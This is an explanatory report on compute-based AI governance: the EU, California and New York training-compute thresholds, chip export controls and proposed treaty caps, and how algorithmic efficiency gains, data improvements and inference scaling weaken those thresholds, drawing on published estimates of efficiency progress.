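# How algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling affect compute-based AI governance

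## What does governing AI through compute involve?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers need to build and run it. "Compute" means both the hardware, chiefly specialised chips in large data centres, and the amount of calculation it performs. Governments regulate both. The United States restricts which countries can buy the most powerful AI chips. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of calculation to create. Some researchers want countries to go further and agree on a limit on the compute used in any training run.

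All of these policies depend on the tendency of models trained with more compute to be more capable. This tendency holds among models built with the same techniques, but techniques keep changing.

### Training and inference

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training finds good values for them. Training software feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts the next token. The software then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. Developers call this first stage pre-training. They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model's better attempts at a task earn higher scores, called rewards.

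Inference is the use of a trained model to respond to requests. The model produces each answer token by token, and its parameters don't change. Training uses compute once, while inference uses it every time someone sends a request. A single request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across all users of a popular system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

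The unit for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while a chip's performance is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Legal thresholds for models use the total, and export rules for chips use the speed.

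### How to count training compute

For most language models a short formula gives the answer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Tracing the error back through the model takes about twice as many, adding another 4. For a model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) trained on 10^13 tokens (10 trillion), training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

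Inference involves only the prediction step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. For the same model, that is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Inference would have used as much compute as training after 30 billion such answers. If 300 million people each asked one question a day, that would take 100 days.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones should be counted. A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this second method as number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak speed of 989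 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation), 10,000 chips would train the example model in about 14 days. Providers may use either method, or another, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

Deciding which compute counts as "training" is harder than doing the multiplication. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). The Commission interprets this broadly. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights (its trained parameters), the compute used to produce those weights counts too. The Commission excludes compute used for safety testing, exploratory research, and generating synthetic data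 that anyone can download. In distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance describes pre-training and because fine-tuning usually added little to the total. As of 2024, it typically added about 1%, and the largest ordinary case they knew of was 14%. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so even the broad count measures the compute used in these stages much better than their effect on performance.

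### Why regulators chose compute

Legislators who want to single out the most capable models need a test that a company can apply before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute at the planning stage, since it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens and reserve the chips. Capability tests and risk estimates are closer to what legislators care about, as Heim and Koessler concede, but these measures are difficult to make, and a developer cannot evaluate a model it has not yet trained.

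Compute is also a rough indicator of a model's capabilities. Scaling laws, empirical curves relating compute to performance, show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers raise compute, data and parameters together. Performance on specific tasks also improves, but less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a regulator can use a FLOP count to estimate roughly what class of model to expect, but it is a poor guide to the model's particular abilities.

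Compute also appeals to regulators because it is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual case that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power draw for billing, and in one line of research, software identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Compute is excludable, unlike data and algorithms, because a government can refuse a licence for a shipment of chips but cannot take back a method once it is public. Refusal works because a handful of firms design and manufacture the leading chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines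 needed for the most advanced ones.

A training run large enough to cross a high compute threshold costs millions of dollars, so the rule does not cover universities, hobbyists and most small companies, and regulators don't need to write an exemption for each.

Supporters of compute thresholds have mostly proposed a limited role for them. Heim and Koessler want to use them as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should bring a model to a regulator's attention and oblige the developer to study it, while the safeguards it needs should depend on evaluations of the model itself.

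### The instruments

| Instrument | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Place legal duties on developers of models above a set amount of training compute | EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP, in force. California's SB 53: 10^26 operations, in force. New York's RAISE Act: 10^26 operations, from 1 January 2027 |
| Chip export controls | Require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to certain countries | US rules in force since October 2022, with later revisions |
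| International caps on training | Would forbid training runs above an agreed size | Proposals only |

Under the EU rules in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and must amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary. The Commission's guidelines treat a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a first indication that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The example model, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. With the same number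 of parameters, it would cross the upper one at about 17 trillion training tokens.

According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

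The first compute threshold in the United States came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then used the same number in Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations as a "frontier developer". But most of the obligations fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

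New York's version was first signed in December 2025. The governor signed an amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original defined large developers by compute. The amendment uses California's revenue threshold instead and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a model's compute. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large ones must also publish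 and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company whose models all stay under 10^26 operations has no obligations under the act, whatever its revenue.

Congress may displace both state laws. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft was law when these reports appeared.

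Export controls predate these thresholds. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, using chip performance to define which products need a licence. The aim is to limit how much compute a rival country can assemble, regardless of what it plans to train.

The international proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. Ansari's survey includes Belfield's plan for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also includes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would register chips and give each one a tamper-proof counter that stops the chip after a set number of operations. So far, these counters exist only as designs.

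### What each instrument has to assume

A compute threshold depends on four assumptions. Ansari identifies three in the EU rule: regulators can trust the reported compute, the threshold separates the more dangerous models from the rest, and it will keep doing so as the field advances. The fourth, implicit in the counting method, is that a model already has most of its capability when the count stops, which is before release. How well these assumptions hold determines the rule's coverage, the share of its target models that it catches.

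Export controls depend on a different set of conditions. The exporting government must be able to track chips after the sale, including when they pass through third countries. Restricted buyers must be unable to get equivalent compute by renting it abroad, pooling weaker chips or making their own chips. The rule must be based on the measure of chip performance that limits AI work in practice. Finally, having fewer good chips must cause a country to develop less capable models, or at least to develop equally capable ones later.

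A treaty capping the number of operations in a training run would have to work among states that may not trust one another. Inspectors would have to find every large cluster and verify what ran on it, and the rules would have to prevent any party from gaining by splitting one run into several smaller ones. The cap would also have to correspond to roughly the same capability for as long as the treaty lasted.

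Three developments affect whether these assumptions hold. The first is algorithmic progress, in which better algorithms, data or training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time. If a new method halves the compute needed, a developer can match the example model's capability with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the legal threshold does not change.

Developers can also reuse stronger models. Some start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and others use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In either case, someone else has already done much of the work. The Commission's method includes the earlier model's compute when a developer builds on its weights but not when the developer trains on its outputs, so two models of similar ability can have very different compute counts.

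Inference scaling, the remaining pressure, raises performance after training by using more compute on each answer or task, for instance by letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. If the example model uses 100,000 tokens on a hard problem instead of 1,000, the answer takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much, while the model's training compute stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

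## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

After one developer reaches a capability, the training compute others need to reach it keeps falling. Most published estimates put the fall at between a factor of 3 and a factor of 60 each year. The example model in the previous section needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about two weeks on 10,000 H100 chips. After two years at 3× a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 37 hours, while at 60× a year, a single H100 could do it in under six weeks.

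### What a compute efficiency gain is

Suppose a developer trains a series of models of different sizes with the same methods and plots their capability against their training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The points form a rising line. The developer then finds a better method, such as a stricter filter for the training text, and trains the series again. The new line lies to the left of the old one because each capability now takes less compute. Ho (2026) calls the size of this shift the compute efficiency gain in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and the compute behind them. If a capability took 10^24 FLOP before the change and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP after it, the gain is a factor of 4.

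The same shift also lets a developer train a more capable model with a fixed amount of compute. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP now gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. Researchers call this larger figure the run's effective compute.

Efficiency improvements may help large training runs more than small ones, but nearly all estimates assume that they don't. The usual name for these improvements, algorithmic progress, is also too narrow, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

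Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they take the improvement in capability, subtract the part they attribute to extra compute, and treat the remainder as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity growth. Errors in the inputs end up in the remainder. For example, many companies keep their training compute secret, and if an outside analyst underestimates it, the model looks more efficient than it is.

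Some researchers report the fall in required compute as a yearly factor, and others as a halving time. A halving time of h months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so a 12-month halving time means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 each year, and a 3-month halving time means it falls by a factor of 16.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

One way to measure the fall is to pick a capability level, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before it. On a chart of training compute against release date, these models form a descending line, and its slope is the rate of decline. Repeating this for several capability levels gives several slopes, which the researcher has to find a way to combine.

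Scher (2025) did this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. Scher then drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented capability levels was about 60×.

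Much of the difference between those two results comes from one capability level, 45 points. The fitted line there shows the required compute falling 30,000× a year, based on only seven months of data. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25×. The first model to reach 45 points was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The gap arose because xAI used more compute than it needed, not because methods improved that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the slope at that level stays above 3,000× a year, so the level looks unreliable for other reasons too. Scher's best guess for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 200×.

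As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on the index. That is an elevenfold fall in training compute, or about 46× a year. But the newer model generates long reasoning before it answers and produced roughly seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so extra inference compute offset some of the saving in training compute.

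### Fitting a curve to all the models

The other method uses every model in a dataset, whether or not it set a record, and fits an equation that relates compute, time and performance. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Its equation for a model's prediction error, L, extends an ordinary scaling law:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

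N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. The new terms, q_N and q_D, represent how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. Both grow by a fixed percentage every year, so a given number of parameters reduces error more in 2023 than in 2015. The researchers find the growth rates that best reproduce the errors of the real models, then use them to calculate how much the compute needed to reach a given error falls each year.

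*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that puts the halving time for the required compute at 8.4 months (with 95% confidence, between 4.5 and 14.3). That is a 2.7× reduction per year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which most later writers round to 3×. Ho reports a recalculation on updated data that kept the central figure but widened the yearly interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The result describes pre-training up to 2023, before developers began to train models to reason, so it is best read as a historical estimate.

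The same group needed a different measure of performance for newer models, because 2025 models all get nearly full marks on tests that could distinguish between 2021 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. It assumes that a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through tests that each shares with other models.

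They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated from families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), since differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

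That answer depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Across the three families, including margins of error, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Other reasonable approaches also change the result. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7×, though this probably attributes gains from better methods to compute, because both increased over the same period. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20×.

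### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency by what customers would pay for a model to complete a benchmark. It multiplies the price companies charged per token between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. The number of tokens matters because newer models often cost less per token but use many more of them. Earlier estimates of the fall in prices, which left out token counts, were as high as 900× a year.

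Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7× on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a software engineering benchmark the estimate was 4.7×, but it came from so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

Prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete. To reduce the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. Prices for these models fell 4.6× a year on the science test and 4.7× on the mathematics test. Hardware costs were falling 30% a year, and after adjusting for that, the declines were 3.2× (90% interval roughly 1.5× to 7×) and 3.3× (roughly 1.4× to 8×). Across all models, before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell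 31× a year in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7× in the lowest.

This 3× is a fall in inference cost. It is weaker evidence about training compute than its closeness to the historical figure suggests, because a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, producing a model that takes little compute to run but a lot to train. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can give a tenfold saving on each use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, accepts the price figure but attributes most of the fall to distillation from ever better large models.

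Ho reviewed most of this evidence in February 2026 and guessed that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training (the stages after pre-training), falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho presented this best guess as a personal judgement and called the evidence behind it "pretty shoddy".

| Source | What it measures | Data | Fall per year | Uncertainty |
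|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%); later 1.5×–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability, among the most capable models | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1×–50× across model families |
| Scher | Training compute to match a capability already reached | Models from March 2023 to September 2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2×–200× (80%), around a best guess of 20× |
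| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open-weight models at a given score, after hardware gains | Prices, April 2024 – November 2025 | About 3× | About 1.5×–7× on science, 1.4×–8× on mathematics (90%) |
| Ho | All training compute, including post-training | Judgement from earlier estimates | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies measured performance differently. The historical study used prediction error on text, while the later studies of training compute used benchmarks. Adding many worked mathematics problems to the training data may raise a model's mathematics score considerably but hardly improve its predictions of ordinary web pages. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Measured progress should therefore be faster on benchmarks than on prediction error, as it is in these studies.

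The estimate also depends on the capability level chosen. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and threshold could change the result about tenfold. If the threshold is easy, early models could reach it with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If it is hard, early models might not have reached it with any realistic amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better algorithms.

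The 6× and 60× figures in the table differ partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what someone has already done. This rate matters for how soon a second or a twentieth developer can build a given model. Frontier progress is how much further better methods take the leading developers than extra compute alone would have. Measuring it exactly would require training a model with 2020 methods and 2025 compute, which nobody has done, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

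There are good reasons for catch-up to be faster. A follower knows that the goal is possible, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute, while Scher included them because real followers do use stronger models. This choice may matter less than it seems, since including distilled models only moved Ho and colleagues' estimate from 6× to 5×. When they tried a method like Scher's, following record-setters within narrow bands of capability, the median was 10× and individual results ranged from 2× to 400×. They considered this method less reliable and had so little data that they used it only as a check. Still, the results suggest that following record-setters produces higher estimates even on similar data, both because it measures catch-up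 and because it starts each trend line with the first model to reach a capability, even if that model used compute inefficiently.

Post-training makes all the recent figures less reliable. Few companies disclose how much compute they use for it. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training, reasoning that post-training accounted for under 10% of compute for the vast majority of the models, but some recent ones, such as Grok 4, used a great deal. Leaving that compute out makes a new model seem to have needed less than it did, and so makes progress look faster. On the other hand, the historical estimate leaves out improvements in post-training, and the later ones capture them only in part, which makes progress look slower. These improvements can be large. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

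The most damaging criticism of the historical estimate is that its equation gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies choose how much data and compute to use after they have seen how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might stop early because it is already ahead, while a weaker rival compensates with more data and compute. Small runs in the dataset would then do surprisingly well, so the fitted equation would understate the value of scale and attribute some of the improvement it produced to the passage of time.

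Whitfill found a sign of this in the constant β, which describes how much extra data helps. It was about 0.37 in experiments that held the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the historical study. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too fast. The rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain, so correcting this would reduce a gain of 3× a year to about 1.13×. The compute needed would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

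Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The original study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. The method can also underestimate progress if the companies with the best methods also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, with true progress of 45% a year, the method's estimate was 93% under a moderate negative correlation between data and quality and 16.5% under a positive one. Even so, Ho, whose study Whitfill was criticizing, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

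Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make scores improve faster than performance in actual use. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results and once from benchmarks on which they had not. The first set gave estimates that were higher by about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test is rough, because a company can tune for a benchmark without publishing its score. But tuning on that scale could not raise the measured rate from 3× a year to 60×.

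### Comparing individual models

Comparing just two models avoids some of these statistical problems. Ho describes a comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from August 2025. They took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions. The scores of other GPT models trained with different amounts of compute can indicate how much the old approach would have needed to match the newer model's score. Dividing that amount by what gpt-oss-20b actually used gives a total gain of between 32× and about 3,100× over five years, or 2× to 5× a year. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how scores rise with compute near the top of the scale. A rate of 1.13× a year would have produced a total gain of less than 2×, so this pair is hard to reconcile with the harshest version of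 Whitfill's correction.

A second pair of models gives a lower figure. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a suite of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold drop in cost. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years is about 1.9× a year, and part of that came from using the chips more efficiently, which reduces the cost but not the FLOP count.

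Both comparisons are evidence against applying the highest rates over long periods. Ho notes that 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two designs are not that different. The sceptical essay makes the same objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year, which would come to 16,000× over seven years. The essay's own estimate for the core learning algorithm, excluding data and the switch to the current type of network, is about 30% a year since 2018. Amodei was describing the current pace, though, and thought it had risen from the 1.68× a year that his team had estimated in 2020. A rate of 10× a year in 2025 is also compatible with a much lower average since 2018. The gains may also be larger for large models than for ones the size of GPT-2,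 which would explain why nanochat shows so little improvement.

### Estimates from 2026

The second half of 2026 has brought few new measurements, though there are new calculations. Epoch AI's list of its work, *AI software progress*, shows no new estimate of the rate between February, when Ho's article appeared, and September. In October, Tadepalli combined four older results, giving half the weight to the price study and a sixth to each of three training studies. One training study covers image recognition, and another gives a rate of just 1.09× a year because it counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. The combined rate is about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gave the price of running models so much weight because the aim was to estimate how efficiently AI systems could do AI research. The combined rate is probably too low for training compute,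 especially for catch-up.

Other papers rely on existing estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3× in its projections but notes an estimate of 6×. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain AI, gives only a range, from 3× to 60×.

The data behind all of these figures end in 2025, and the pace seems to have picked up since the period that produced the 3× estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its combined capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Training compute for leading models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Some of the extra capability comes from running models for longer, but some probably comes from better training, and AI companies now report that their own models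 speed up their research. For the next few years, a catch-up rate of around 10× a year is a more reasonable working assumption than 3×, which better describes the decade before 2023.

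## Would limits on compute slow better algorithms too?

Developers might find algorithmic improvements more slowly under a cap on training runs. Some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer limited to small runs would gain less from them. Researchers also need compute to find new methods, because they test ideas by training models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^23 FLOP in three years, and the cap will soon restrain very few developers. This forecast assumes that the cap doesn't slow the rate of improvement.

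### Methods that work better at scale

A scale-dependent innovation is an improvement whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. It might cut the compute needed to train a small model by half and a very large one by 99%. On a chart of capability against compute, it shifts the line to the left and makes it steeper.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for innovations of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The historical estimate of 8-month halving times implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the researchers wanted to know which inventions were responsible. They started with a small Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The researchers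 also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer processes a whole passage at once. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the Transformer would be 21.7× more efficient than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9× because the improvements overlap. Even with outside estimates for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100×.

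These were very small models, so the researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results for each:

prediction error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times more compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9× at roughly 10^15 FLOP and 29× at roughly 3 × 10^16. (The first version of the paper had 6.3× and 26×, the figures Ho quotes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.) Unlike the LSTM, a Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern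 one.

The other scale-dependent innovation corrected earlier advice on how to spend compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. For 100 times more compute, their formula called for about 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, which in this case means tenfold each. They trained a model this way and named it Chinchilla. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew.

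Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and found a total gain of 3,360×. This is the product of 352× from the switch to Transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from everything else. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In the first version of the paper, they extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000×.

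On this account, much of what looked like a decade of steady algorithmic progress came from one invention, the Transformer, becoming more valuable as training runs grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer who adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models. The developer's algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM.

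A cap on compute would stop that kind of progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 depended on growth in compute. Efficiency rose 21,400× as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155× if compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of that smaller gain came from the Transformer. A treaty limit on training runs would then last longer than expected if the compute needed for a given capability fell 3× a year.

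The weak point is the extrapolation, because all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the researchers extended that line across about five orders of magnitude. An error of up to 25% in the gap between the two exponents could put the total gain anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, and a well-tuned one might do better than the line predicts, which would make the gain smaller. The gain could also be larger than estimated, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from these designs grows with scale, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20.

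Scale-dependence also matters much less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a company that compares this year's methods with last year's. Its training compute has perhaps tripled in that time, so the value of older inventions can't have grown much. In Davidson's made-up example, a measured gain of about 3.3× falls to 2.5× when compute is held fixed. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and has asked them to publish the data.

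Scale-dependence also cannot explain the fastest catch-up. The newer of the two Alibaba models in the previous section outscored the older one despite using an eleventh of the training compute. Methods that work best in large runs would have favoured the older model. Something else must have improved, and the most likely candidate is the training data.

### How much of the gain comes from better data

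In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that recent models differ from older ones mainly in their training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. AI companies also pay specialists to write problems and worked solutions, and two suppliers of this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience in the field and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

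Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both gave a gain of 1.57× a year, well below most estimates of algorithmic progress.

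These results support Millidge, but only for small models. Small models have little spare capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected data, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think their test understates the value of model research, much of which went into keeping very large training runs stable and fitting them into memory. That work lets developers use more compute but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed for a small model. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, which might have raised the data share further.

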